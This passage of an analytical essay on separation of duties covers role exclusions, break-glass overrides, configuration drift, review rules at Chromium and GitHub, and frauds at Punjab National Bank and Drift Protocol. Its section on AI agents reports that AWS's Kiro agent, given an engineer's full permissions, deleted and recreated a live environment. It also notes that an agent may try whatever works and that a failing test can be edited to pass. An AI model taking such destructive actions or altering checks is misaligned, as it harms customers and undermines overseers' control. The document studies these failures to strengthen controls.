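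Organizations often use a simpler check. They declare certain roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold them together, and a program can quickly test each person's roles against these exclusions. However, somebody still has to establish that the exclusions guarantee the policy. Li and colleagues proved that deciding whether they do is also coNP-complete, even if every exclusion covers just two roles and the policy only requires that no single user hold all the permissions. They called the result "quite surprising", because people had used such constraints for years without questioning whether they were sufficient.

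The guarantee can also disappear later, when a role's permissions change. Suppose the Engineering role can order goods, the Finance role can pay for them, and nobody may hold both roles. If an administrator gives Finance the permission to order, everyone in Finance can now order and pay alone. The degradation is silent because the exclusion test still passes, since nobody holds both roles. Adding more exclusions between roles can't fix this while a role that people need contains both permissions.

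### What the hardness results mean in practice

These results are less discouraging for a system of moderate size. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. When the policy requires two people, a program only has to check whether any single user holds every permission. When it requires three, the program has to check every pair of users, which is about 800 million pairs for this bank and still manageable.

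The program also needs to check only one user from each group with the same permissions for a given task, because those users are interchangeable. A task with four permissions allows at most 15 non-empty combinations, however many people the bank employs, and these form only 105 pairs. The search becomes difficult only when a policy involves many separate permissions and requires many people, which is unusual for payments or code changes.

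Checking whether exclusions guarantee a policy can be harder, but Li and colleagues showed how to translate that question into a standard logic problem. Existing programs called SAT solvers answer most such problems efficiently. An organization needs to repeat this check only when it changes the role hierarchy or gives a role a relevant permission, not whenever an employee changes jobs. It can also generate the exclusions from the policy instead of writing them by hand. *Constraint Generation for Separation of Duty*, by Chen and Li, examines how to do this for an existing role hierarchy.

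Incomplete data is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. Li and colleagues assume that holding one permission never implies holding another, and they count every user as a separate party. The delegation at Ronin broke both assumptions, since anyone with access to Sky Mavis's systems could also use the DAO's signature. A check of the official list of keyholders would have found nothing wrong. In the payment example, a program would miss Priya's second approval unless its data showed that she could run jobs as the payroll account. Automated re-checking after every change is worthwhile only if the data includes allowlists, service accounts and tools as well as roles.

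### Conflicts that auditors do find

Nick Leeson ran both trading and settlement for the Singapore futures business of Barings, a London merchant bank, so he controlled the records that should have exposed his losses. The bank's internal auditors had pointed out this conflict in 1994, but he still held both jobs when the losses destroyed the bank in February 1995. Whereas a better search for old delegations might have prevented the theft at Ronin, Barings had already found its problem and failed to act on it.

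Auditors and managers report visible conflicts of this sort quite often. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, most companies listed in the United States have had to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and larger ones also need an auditor's opinion. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023) counted 1,740 companies whose managers judged those controls ineffective in fiscal 2022, which was 24.4 percent of all companies that filed an assessment. Of these 1,740 companies, 1,006 (57.8 percent) cited segregation of duties, or about one in seven of all companies that filed.

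The rate is much lower among companies large enough to need an auditor's opinion. Auditors gave 7.6 percent of these companies an adverse opinion and cited segregation of duties in 39.3 percent of those cases, or about 3 percent of all the companies they audited. Staffing explains much of the difference, because a company with two accountants has few ways to divide the work.

More recent figures suggest that little has changed. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) found that 238 of 3,307 annual reports for fiscal 2025 disclosed a material weakness, a serious flaw in financial controls. Lack of segregation of duties was one of five themes that each affected at least a fifth of those companies. User access problems were also common, including late removal of access from people who had left and inadequate reviews of who still had it. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures* reports that 76 percent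 of adverse management assessments in 2025 came from companies that had reported problems before, the highest share in twenty years.

*Federal Information Security*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that in fiscal 2016 most of the 24 major federal agencies had weaknesses in five areas, including segregation of duties.

These figures count organizations that disclosed a problem, not individual conflicts, and they provide little information about undiscovered conflicts. A company whose access records looked like Priya's could pass its assessment and appear in the data as sound. The true rate is therefore probably higher, but the reports can't be used to estimate by how much.

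### When an AI agent inherits a role

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that errors involving Amazon's own AI tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to a summary in The Standard, engineers let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours.

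According to the report, as covered by The Decoder, AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and given them the same permissions. Such changes would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in either case.

Amazon disputed the report. It said that only one event had occurred, which affected a single service for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions. It attributed the event to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent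 had deleted the environment.

The two accounts conflict on the number of outages and on whether AI was to blame, but in both, the engineer's role allowed a damaging change that should have been harder to make. Amazon's response also supports the claim about missing approval, since its new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Amazon would have had little reason to add this review if it had already been mandatory for this engineer.

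Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. But an employee may hold an unnecessary permission for years and never think of using it, whereas an agent trying to finish a task may try whatever works. Roles that were acceptable for people may therefore be too broad for the agents that inherit them. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-designed system, authority should only narrow with each delegation. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave the agent all of the engineer's permissions.

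### An engineer who approves an agent's change

The Stack observed that Amazon had not said who counts as a "peer" in its new review. This matters when an engineer asks an AI agent for a change, reads the result and approves it. The log may then show two names, the agent as author and the engineer as reviewer, though only one person was involved.

For separateness, an engineer and the agent that writes code at their request are one party, because the engineer chooses the task and can keep rewording the request until the agent produces the desired change. An agent might refuse an openly malicious request, but a dishonest engineer could split it into innocent-looking pieces. An honest engineer who has misunderstood the problem may also ask for the wrong thing and then approve it because it matches the request. The engineer's review still gives some protection against the agent's mistakes, since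 the engineer did not write the code and can read it as critically as a colleague's work.

The software-hosting company GitHub reached the same answer for Copilot, its coding agent. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals for a pull request (a proposed change to its code), approval from the person who asked Copilot for it does not count toward the required number. An earlier version of the rule, from 2025, was slightly stricter because it stopped people from approving the pull request at all if they had started the work by assigning the issue to Copilot.

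Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* states that Copilot's changes list the developer who requested them as a co-author. With one required approval, the requester and the reviewer are the two people required by SLSA's two-person level. If the requester's approval counted, one person could both request and approve a change.

The rule may have a gap when several people direct the same agent. According to GitHub, Copilot responds to comments from anyone with permission to change the project, and by default it adds its edits directly to the pull request. As written, the rule excludes approval from the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. If it excludes no one else, a second engineer could tell Copilot to add something harmful to a colleague's pull request and then give the one approval it needs. The colleague would appear to be the other party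 but might never have seen the addition.

GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes another safeguard, which applies before the code is merged. GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor, so automated workflows do not run on its changes until a person approves them. These workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, so the agent's code could inherit much more authority than the agent has. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement to get test results faster.

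In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approvals count toward the number required. The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and any later change to the code cancels the approval. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent.

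The September announcement mentions no exception for changes that Copilot wrote. If Copilot's approvals count for those changes too, an engineer on a project that requires one approval could ask Copilot to write a change, get its approval and merge the change without involving anyone else. The engineer's own approval would still not count, but the smallest controlling group would be one person. Requiring two approvals would bring the group back to two people, as long as Copilot could supply only one approval and the other came from someone who had not directed the change.

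## Emergency overrides

An emergency override is an authorized way to act without the normal approvals. It is also called break-glass access, after fire alarms that people reach by breaking a pane of glass. Priya could also release a payment alone, but her access was unintended and came from a chain of group memberships that nobody had traced.

A bypass also skips the approvals, but without authorization, as when an engineer copies a file straight to a live server to avoid code review. An exemption is authorized but stays in effect, like the one SLSA allows for trusted robots, whereas an override should cover one event and then end.

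If one person can invoke the override, the smallest controlling group is one person even when there is no emergency, because that person can claim one at any time. This leaves a weaker rule that lets one person act alone, and its value depends on whether others soon find out.

### When acting alone is worth the risk

The argument for an override starts from the cost of waiting. Let c be the cost of an hour's delay, t the hours that a second approval would take, H the cost of a harmful action, and d the amount by which skipping the approval raises the chance of one. Acting alone is worthwhile when

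c · t > d · H

Suppose an outage costs $40,000 an hour and no second engineer can respond for half an hour, so waiting costs $20,000. A wrong fix would cost $1 million, and a second engineer would cut the chance of one from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Skipping the approval then costs $5,000 on average, so the engineer should go ahead. On an ordinary afternoon, waiting half an hour might cost only $50, and the engineer should wait for approval.

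In medicine, delay can do more harm than error. Hystad (2014) notes in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, that most safety-critical systems refuse access in cases of doubt, whereas a hospital has to grant it.

However, the calculation assumes an honest user. A dishonest user both declares the emergency and acts in it, so d may be close to 1. The usual argument therefore adds three premises, which have proved less reliable: emergencies are rare, the system records every use of the override, and someone reviews each use afterwards.

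### Google's two kinds of break-glass

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes two emergency routes. In one, a colleague approves the responder's entry to a group with access to live systems, or their use of a powerful role, and the responder can then take unusual steps for which no procedure exists. The smallest group that can control the system is still two people, but the colleague has approved a broad power and knows much less about what will follow than someone approving a single command.

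The other route bypasses the authorization system completely, for cases such as a bad update that locks out many staff. Barrett and colleagues would generally limit it to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running. Google's internal network normally gives a computer no extra trust for its location, so the emergency route into the network should work only from "panic rooms" with additional physical locks.

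Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in 2024, describes an override for software releases. Borg runs Google's programs, and before starting one it normally checks that the code has met requirements such as review. In an emergency, a developer can set a flag that overrides this check, but must give a justification, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

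The snapshot lets a reviewer read exactly what ran, but many overrides leave a poorer record. Barrett and colleagues warn that if break-glass opens an interactive session, a log entry for opening it reveals little about what the person did there, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many session-recording tools. An override whose use is described as recorded may therefore leave only a name and a time in the log.

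At least once a day, another process checks for programs that do not meet current policy, including any still running after an emergency release. It notifies the owners, who have to act, so an emergency release could stay in place if they ignored the notices. Google gives no figures for how often developers use the flag, so the paper is good evidence about the design but does not show that use is rare.

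### Exceptions in hospital records

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital record system that assigned permissions by role but let staff make exceptions. They concluded that exceptions were too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptional. According to a conference report by Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007), *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference*, about 25 percent of accesses were exceptions, and these were concentrated in certain wards.

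Some of these systems allow both routine exceptions, for lawful, ordinary access that the rules don't cover, and emergency access, for urgent cases. Emergency access commonly requires a reason and a password and expires after a set time. Hystad reports a later study by Rostad of eight hospitals in central Norway, where in one month routine exceptions made up 17 percent of record views and emergency access 0.07 percent. The underlying counts, 54,096 and 67, don't match these percentages if both are shares of the same total, because 67 would then be about 0.02 percent. With either figure, routine exceptions were hundreds of times more common.

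Emergencies were rare in these hospitals, and the routine exception had become a normal way to work. Permissions were tied to departments, but patients moved between them, so staff used the exception to keep up with them. The 17 percent share mainly reflects how badly the rules fitted the work, and most of those views were probably legitimate. But someone snooping on a neighbour would leave the same kind of entry as thousands of colleagues doing their jobs.

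Reviewing all those entries would be impractical. Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, had more than a million record lookups in October 2010, and an earlier study there had put routine exceptions at about 15 percent of opened documents. If that share still applied, staff made some 150,000 exceptions that month. At one minute each, reviewing them would take 2,500 hours, or a month's full-time work for about sixteen people. The stated reasons would often be of little help to reviewers, because a third of the heaviest users did not choose theirs deliberately. Rostad and Edsberg also judged an audit for misuse infeasible because the log was so large and the reasons in it were uninformative.

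Software can narrow the search to a manageable workload. Hystad describes a pilot at Oslo University Hospital in which a program scored about 7.3 million lookups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 of them especially high scores, and clinic managers followed up 29. The program could find only the kinds of misuse its designers had thought of, and the pilot tested eight of their seventeen scenarios.

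*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar experience with a much smaller set of records, the genetic reports at the São João hospital in Porto. By law, only a defined group could open these reports directly. From May 2009, anyone else saw a warning and had to give a reason before continuing. By the end of 2012, staff outside the group had opened reports 3,071 times, against 567 times for the authorized group, so the override accounted for 84 percent of completed accesses. Outsiders' share had also been 84 percent before the override existed, when nothing stopped them from opening the reports.

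The warning had some effect, since people outside the group abandoned 45 percent of their attempts. But they nearly always did so by closing the browser, and some may have tried again later. The reasons users gave suggest that the list of authorized staff was wrong. In 525 of the 1,008 justifications they wrote, users said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test.

### Chromium's "to be reviewed"

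Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, long let developers add code before anyone had reviewed it. The author wrote "TBR" ("to be reviewed") and a reviewer's address in the change's description, approved it themselves, and was supposed to deal with any comments later.

Abd-El-Malek (2013) complained in *PSA*, a March notice to Chromium's developers, that people were using TBR for normal work. TBR was acceptable for repairing a broken build, reverting or merging changes, and notifying the owners of code affected by an interface change that had already been properly reviewed. It was not acceptable just because a change was simple or a reviewer was absent.

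In their replies, developers explained how the habit had spread. One code owner wrote that most of the TBRs he received were for changes that the author considered trivial. Another developer suspected that people had seen legitimate TBRs and concluded that any trivial change qualified, and added that some of these changes had broken the build. A third complained of waiting four or five days for an owner to review fewer than ten lines. Lei Zhang often saw changes that named him as the reviewer although he had never received an email about them, so the record listed a reviewer who did not know there was anything to review.

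A later version of the policy, Chromium's *Code Reviews*, also allowed TBR for documentation, but developers were still not supposed to use it just because a change was urgent or a reviewer was slow. Pressure to make TBR easier to use continued. Gable (2018), in *RFC*, proposed a simpler command for it, and one developer objected that this would give too much weight to an author's own approval. Later that year, Charette (2018), in *Changing policy for TBR of mechanical changes*, suggested naming just one owner when a mechanical change touched many directories, to avoid involving fifty people. The other owners would then not have been asked to review the change, even afterwards.

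Chromium announced that from late 2020 an audit service would file a bug report for every change that had only its author's approval. On 24 March 2021 the review system began to block such changes. Chromium's *Mandatory Code-Review and Native OWNERS* explains that developers had used TBR to bypass the owners' approval, which affected the integrity of Chrome's source code.

The project replaced TBR with several narrower routes. A program called Rubber Stamper can approve changes that it can show to be harmless, such as a clean reversal of a recent change, but it never also supplies the owner's approval, because one person could then quietly remove a security fix. Large mechanical changes can skip the owners but still need a second human. A small group can push code directly in an emergency.

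In *PSA* (2022), another notice about Chromium's review rules, a reviewer complained that under the stricter rules, asking for a small change to a test would delay the work by at least a day, because colleagues abroad had to approve it again. Such delays can renew the demand for shortcuts. It is often better to drop a check that adds little, as Grieve did in *PSA* (2024) after finding that one type of owner's review was usually a rubber stamp.

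### How an override becomes the normal route

People first use an override outside an emergency because the normal route is slow and the change looks harmless. Usually nothing goes wrong, which makes the next use easier to justify. These uses also remove a reason to fix the normal route, because the people it delayed most have stopped using it.

If an override has no expiry, one use can leave access open for months, as the forgotten allowlist at Ronin did. An override that expires after a few hours forces the user to ask again, which at least shows that the need has continued.

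As break-glass use grows, the log accumulates more entries than reviewers can check carefully. Reviewers under pressure then close cases based on the stated reason alone, and users learn which reasons are accepted. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture that values auditing, audits can become rubber stamps and break-glass use can become routine. At Google, a team may review the past week's break-glass uses at its regular meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps opening a resource they do not need. When they see repeated use for a genuine task, they also learn which normal procedure to improve.

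### Measures that reveal the change

An organization can detect this drift from records it probably already has.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides as a share of all actions | A high or rising share | The share falls if managers give everyone wider permanent access |
| Uses per person | One person giving the same reason for months | People who are on call more often will need it more |
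| Time to review | Reviews that come weeks later | An average of finished reviews omits uses that nobody reviewed |
| Share of reviews that reverse anything | No reversals in a long series | Careful users also produce few reversals |
| Overrides still open after the emergency | Any without an owner and an end date | Someone may close the ticket but leave the access in place |

Sørlandet Hospital in Norway shows the problem with the first measure. According to Hystad, when the hospital introduced a new system in 2012, it granted wider access than planned, partly because staff found the exceptions cumbersome. Wider access would reduce the number of overrides without improving privacy.

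Counting overrides per person would have revealed a problem in Porto. One of the three heaviest users overrode the block 131 times in under four years, and every time chose the reason that they belonged, or should have belonged, to the authorized group. Anyone who properly reviewed the first few uses would have either added this person to the group or told them to stop.

A series of reviews without a reversal is harder to interpret. If 2 percent of overrides were unjustified and reviewers recognized every one, the chance of finding none in 200 reviews would be 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent. Such a result means that either users are unusually careful or reviewers are not really checking, and someone would have to re-examine a sample of cases to find out which.

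### An override that nobody has tried

Very low use is also a risk. Staff may not know how to invoke the override, the people entitled to use it may have left, or it may depend on the system that has failed. Google also intends its emergency procedure as a backup in case the release check itself fails, so the procedure has to work without it.

Fear of the log can also keep people from using access they need. Hystad cites a 2008 survey in which 5.1 percent of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would record it. In a 2011 study, 14.7 percent agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they needed professionally. A warning stern enough to deter every snooper would probably also deter some doctors from opening records they need.

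Barrett and colleagues recommend that the teams responsible for live services test the break-glass mechanism regularly. In a useful drill, someone who did not design the override uses it from start to finish while the normal authorization system is unavailable, then confirms that the access has closed again. Teams should mark these uses as drills in the log so that they do not inflate the override rate or make it easy to pass off a real override as a drill.

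## Configuration drift

Configuration drift is the gradual divergence of a system's actual settings from the intended ones. For example, the written policy may still require two approvals while the software accepts one. A change to the settings behind an approval rule can let everyone act alone from then on, and the approval log will look no different. An emergency override, by contrast, covers one event and leaves a record of who acted alone.

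### Five changes that leave the policy intact

| Change | Typical reason | Condition that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone switches the rule off | A migration or urgent repair, after which nobody switches it back on | Coverage |
| Someone alters the quorum or the membership | Approvers are slow, or one of them leaves | Separateness or error independence, but sometimes neither |
| The exemption list grows | A robot, a folder or a team needs to move faster | Coverage |
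| Someone builds a new route to the action without the rule | A new tool, supplier or payment channel | Coverage |
| Someone edits the test that guarded the rule | The test fails after another change | None at first |

Anyone who checks a single setting can see whether the rule is off. A long exemption list is harder to judge, because the rule is still on and somebody had a reason for every entry. A new route is harder still to find, because it leaves the old one unchanged, so an inspector has to know that the new one exists.

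Lowering the quorum from three approvals to two need not break any of the four conditions, since two separate people may still examine every request. But a harmful request becomes more likely to pass, because fewer approvers have to miss it. Suppose each of five approvers misses one harmful request in ten, their errors are independent, and the requester can ask all five. A harmful request then has about a 0.9 percent chance of collecting three approvals and about an 8.1 percent chance of collecting two. Keeping the quorum at three but adding three more approvers raises the chance from 0.9 to 3.8 percent.

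A membership change can also break separateness if one person ends up with two seats, or error independence if a newcomer shares the others' blind spots. Replacing the model behind an AI reviewer counts as a membership change, even if the account keeps its name.

Editing a failing test so that it passes removes the evidence of a problem without fixing the problem. A company might have an automated test that tries to merge code with only one approval and passes only if the system refuses. If an engineer turns off the rule requiring a second approval during a migration, the test will fail, and the engineer may edit it to expect the merge to succeed. If both edits go into one proposed change, the reviewer will see that every test passes. Many organizations have no such test. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that critical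 access settings often go untested or get only improvised manual tests.

### Protection settings on code repositories

GitHub lets a project protect its main branch so that nobody can merge a change until someone other than the author has approved it. In the classic version of this feature, administrators are exempt unless someone selects an extra option, so an administrator can merge unreviewed code alone. Because the exemption belongs to the role, anyone made an administrator for another reason, such as to manage the project's connections to other services, also gains it.

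Approvals also remain valid after later edits by default, so an author can get a harmless first version approved and then add more code. This breaks the examination condition, because the reviewer never judged the version that the project merged. An option cancels old approvals whenever the code changes, but teams may leave it off because even fixing a typo would then mean waiting for a new approval.

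Automated accounts can undermine separateness. GitHub has a setting that lets a project's automated workflows approve changes. When it is on, an engineer who can edit a workflow can use it to approve their own code, much as Priya could approve a payment through the payroll account.

Most data on how many projects enforce review come from Scorecard, an Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) program that rates the security practices of code repositories from 0 to 10. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), a study of its early results, found that only 10 percent of packages in npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code, passed the branch-protection check. The share that required review was probably smaller, because a package could pass by meeting only the lowest of five tiers, which covers basics such as stopping people from deleting the branch.

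*Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) examined 3,248 scientific software repositories. Twenty-seven percent prevented people from deleting a branch or overwriting its history, but only 15.1 percent required a reviewer's approval before a merge. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) scored 5,937 such repositories and found a median of 2.9, compared with 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organization. It attributes the gap mainly to weaker adoption of practices such as branch protection and code review, not to missing data.

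Projects can review code without enforcing review, but many updates get little review. *OpenSSF Scorecard* cites a 2022 study that found a median review coverage of 27.2 percent for package updates.

The samples differ too much to show a trend, and a snapshot doesn't show whether a project dropped its rule or never had one. Some projects have only one maintainer, who has nobody to ask for a review. Still, the figures show that enforced review is uncommon in public code, so a company that relies on open-source packages shouldn't assume that two people saw each change.

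According to *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025), earlier versions of Scorecard gave a full 10 on some checks of automated workflows and software dependencies to projects that had no workflows or dependency data, so users could mistake a missing safeguard for a perfect one. The tool now records −1 when it has no evidence and keeps 0 for a check that the project failed.

### How administrators fix refused access

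Administrators loosen many settings to resolve complaints from people who can't do their jobs. Xu and colleagues (2017) studied how administrators handle such complaints in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues) describes their sample as 486 real cases, including posts from online question-and-answer sites. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) reports that the fix granted too much access in 38.1 percent of the cases.

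Xu and colleagues traced many of these mistakes to trial and error, which they blamed largely on uninformative error messages. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user couldn't download a file from a server, and the log recorded only "Permission denied". The cause was a setting that blocked files whose names matched a pattern. Without knowing this, the administrator tried several fixes, some of which gave more users access to the server.

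To test whether better messages would help, Shen and colleagues gave 32 administrators six real problems of this kind. The administrators introduced 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with messages that identified who had tried to do what and which setting had stopped them. The more detailed messages also reduced diagnosis time by 64.2 percent on average. This is a large effect for a change that takes little effort, although six problems is a small sample.

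The people in Xu's sample had often gone online for help, so they may have had harder problems or less experience than most administrators, and 38.1 percent may be too high as a general rate. A much lower rate would still matter, because Shen and colleagues note that excess access can go unnoticed for months, until an attacker uses it. If 4 percent of fixes grant too much access and nobody reverses them, there is about a 56 percent chance that at least one of twenty fixes has left excess access in place.

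The studies concern permissions in general, but approval rules draw the same kind of complaint. When a team can't release its work because an approver is on holiday, the narrow fix is to appoint a substitute for two weeks. Exempting the team's folder from approval is quicker, and nobody will complain about it afterwards.

### Punjab National Bank

Between 2011 and 2017, staff at a Mumbai branch of Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned Indian bank, issued about 1,200 guarantees that never appeared in the bank's main ledger. The fraud became public in early 2018. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, put the fraud at $1.77 billion in *RBI's statement on fraud in Punjab National Bank* (2018) and blamed misconduct by one or more employees and a failure of internal controls.

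The guarantees were letters of undertaking, which let an Indian importer borrow from a foreign bank on PNB's promise to repay. *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi*, Westminster Magistrates' Court's 2021 ruling on India's request to extradite a jeweller whose firms had received these letters, describes how the procedure should have worked. The branch head would approve a letter if the customer had enough credit or deposited 110 percent of the amount in cash. Staff would then send the promise over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international payments, and enter the liability in the core banking system, PNB's main ledger.

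The foreign bank released the money based on the SWIFT message. PNB tracked what it owed through ledger entries, but staff could send the message without making one. The judge found that Gokulnath Shetty, an official at the branch, had issued letters to Modi's firms without the ledger entries or the required cash. An employee of Modi's group told investigators that Shetty also used to hand the bank's original paperwork back to the firms within days.

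The firms used new letters to repay earlier ones, so foreign banks got their money and had little reason to complain. PNB should have charged about 2.37 billion rupees in commission on the last 150 letters, and it collected 78 million. The shortfall might have exposed the scheme, but PNB didn't expect fees for guarantees it didn't know about.

Shetty retired in May 2017. The following January, Modi's firms asked for more letters. Officials wanted a full cash deposit, and they discovered that eight earlier letters, due within days, were missing from the ledger. They eventually counted 150 unpaid letters worth about $1 billion. India's Ministry of Finance put the wider fraud at 129.7 billion rupees (about $2 billion) and traced it back to March 2011 in *PNB scam* (2018), a written answer to parliament.

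The court decided only that Modi had a case to answer. His lawyers argued that the letters were a long-standing credit arrangement that PNB's senior managers knew about. The judge found this implausible, partly because the letters were not in the ledger. Whether or not senior managers knew, the bank issued guarantees worth a billion dollars without the entry its own rules required. Solicitors Journal's *Nirav Modi extradition* reports that the High Court refused to reopen his extradition appeal in March 2026.

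The coverage condition failed because SWIFT was a route to the money that bypassed the ledger. PNB may never have connected the two systems, in which case the control was faulty from the start. Unconnected systems were common. Roy reports in *PNB fraud* that Indian banks ran between 68 and 169 processes from outside suppliers and had not integrated most of them with their ledgers.

The Reserve Bank of India (2018) disclosed that it had confidentially warned banks about misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016, and that they had been "at varying levels" in adopting its safeguards. According to Business Standard, it later told the finance ministry that PNB's managers had assured it they were implementing the 2016 instructions. On that account, the central bank was relying on PNB's word, much as Chrome relies on a log operator's own declaration that it is independent.

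PNB's repairs addressed the missing link. According to India's Ministry of Finance, a separate team outside the branches releases payment messages only after checking them against the ledger, and auditors carry out daily reconciliation. A dishonest branch official would now need either help from that team or a false ledger entry that others could see.

A year later the problem was still widespread. The Reserve Bank of India assessed 50 major banks, sent notices to 49 and fined 36 for breaching one or more of its directions. Among other things, the directions required banks to link SWIFT to the ledger and to keep the people who authorize ledger entries from also operating SWIFT. Bankers quoted in BusinessWorld's *RBI fines 19 lenders for non-compliance on SWIFT use rules* called the breaches petty and procedural. Some probably were, but a breach of the staffing direction would not be, because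 keeping those two groups apart is the separateness condition. The central bank did not publish what each bank had done wrong.

### Drift Protocol

Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026 in a theft that Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributes to North Korean actors.

A group called the Security Council controlled the exchange's most powerful settings. At the time of the theft, according to the security firm BlockSec, any two of its five members could replace administrators, create markets, change the sources of price data and alter withdrawal limits, all with immediate effect.

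Those settings were about five days old. Blockaid, another security firm, reports that Drift carried out a planned migration around 27 March because the council's membership was changing, and that the new configuration required two of five signatures and had a waiting period of zero seconds. The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, reports that the analysis firm TRM Labs found the migration had removed an earlier waiting period. This is second-hand but fits Blockaid's account. It is less clear whether the migration also lowered the number of required signatures.

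A waiting period is separate from the four conditions and gives the members who did not sign time to find and cancel a bad approval. If the other three members each check pending actions and miss a harmful one 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand. According to Blockaid, two members at Drift had signed transactions without understanding what they would do. The examination condition had therefore failed, and with no delay, their colleagues had no time to cancel the transactions. A delay would have helped only if someone was watching, and at Ronin nobody noticed the missing money for six days.

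Auditors had cleared Drift in 2022 and again in February 2026, according to Autheo, a technology vendor. The February audit could not have covered settings that Drift adopted in late March.

### When every change had approval

Requiring approval for every change to a setting would stop an administrator from quietly switching a rule off, and it would catch many trial-and-error fixes. It works less well when each change is sound on its own but the combination is harmful.

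Suppose a company requires a second person to approve all code on its main branch, and its deployment tool releases code only from that branch. Over six months, managers approve three changes.

- In January, developers get a scratch branch without review, where they can try out ideas. The managers confirm that the deployment tool won't release anything from it.
- In March, the operations team needs to release fixes for older versions, which have their own branches. The managers let the tool release from any protected branch, after confirming that every protected branch requires review.
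- In June, someone deletes the scratch branch by accident and several people lose work. The managers protect it against deletion.

The scratch branch is now a protected branch, so any developer can put unreviewed code on it and release it without anyone else's approval. At each step the managers checked a relevant fact and got the right answer, and the June change made the settings stricter. A program that compared the actual settings with the approved ones would find no differences.

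The change manager could fairly answer that the June review should have considered the deployment tool, but reviewers would then have to compare each change with every other setting, including those that belong to other teams. Forty settings have 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. It is more practical to have a program check after every change whether one person can now release unreviewed code. The change manager's objection is right if change management includes that check, but if reviewers only approve each change on its merits, drift can continue even when all the paperwork is in order.

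Chrome's rules for certificate logs changed in a similar way. Dropping the requirement for independent logs was reasonable while a Google log was mandatory, and there were sensible reasons for dropping the Google log later, but together the two decisions allowed logs with a secret common owner to satisfy the rule. Drift's combination of two-of-five signatures and immediate effect was also worse than either setting alone. Two signatures out of five might be acceptable with a delay of several days, and immediate effect might be acceptable if all five signatures were required.

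Some changes never reach the approvers, because a supplier makes them. If GitHub had made Copilot's approvals count by default, many projects would have gained an approver without anyone on those projects filing a change request.

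## Approvals given without a separate judgement

Correct settings and separate people do not guarantee separate judgements. Suppose a payment needs two approvals, and Lena gives the first after reading the invoice. She writes to Omar: "Checked the Hartley invoice, $40,000, all fine." Omar opens the request, sees the name and amount he expects, and approves it. Both used their own accounts and the system enforced the rule, so coverage and separateness hold. But if Lena misread the invoice, Omar probably did not notice.

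Omar made a primed check, a second check made after seeing or hearing the first checker's result. An approver may also rely on the other checker and put in less effort because somebody else is responsible too. This can affect the first checker as well as the second, even if neither knows what the other found. Habit can affect even someone working alone, since approving tends to become automatic after hundreds of harmless requests. Two careful approvers can still depend on shared evidence, such as a screen that shows both the same wrong figure.

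Priming, reliance and habit weaken the examination condition. Shared evidence causes error independence to fail, even if both approvers examine the request properly. Telling people to concentrate might help with habit, but it won't help approvers whose screens show false information.

The cost of a missing judgement is easy to work out in a simple case. Let p again be the chance that an approver who examines a harmful request misses the harm, and let q be the share of requests that the second approver really examines. If the second approver agrees automatically with the rest, the chance that a harmful request passes is

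p × (1 − q + qp)

When p is 10 percent, this is 1 percent if the second approver examines every request, 5.5 percent if they examine half, and 9.1 percent if they examine one in ten.

### What nurses did on the wards

Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where many policies require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors on wards.

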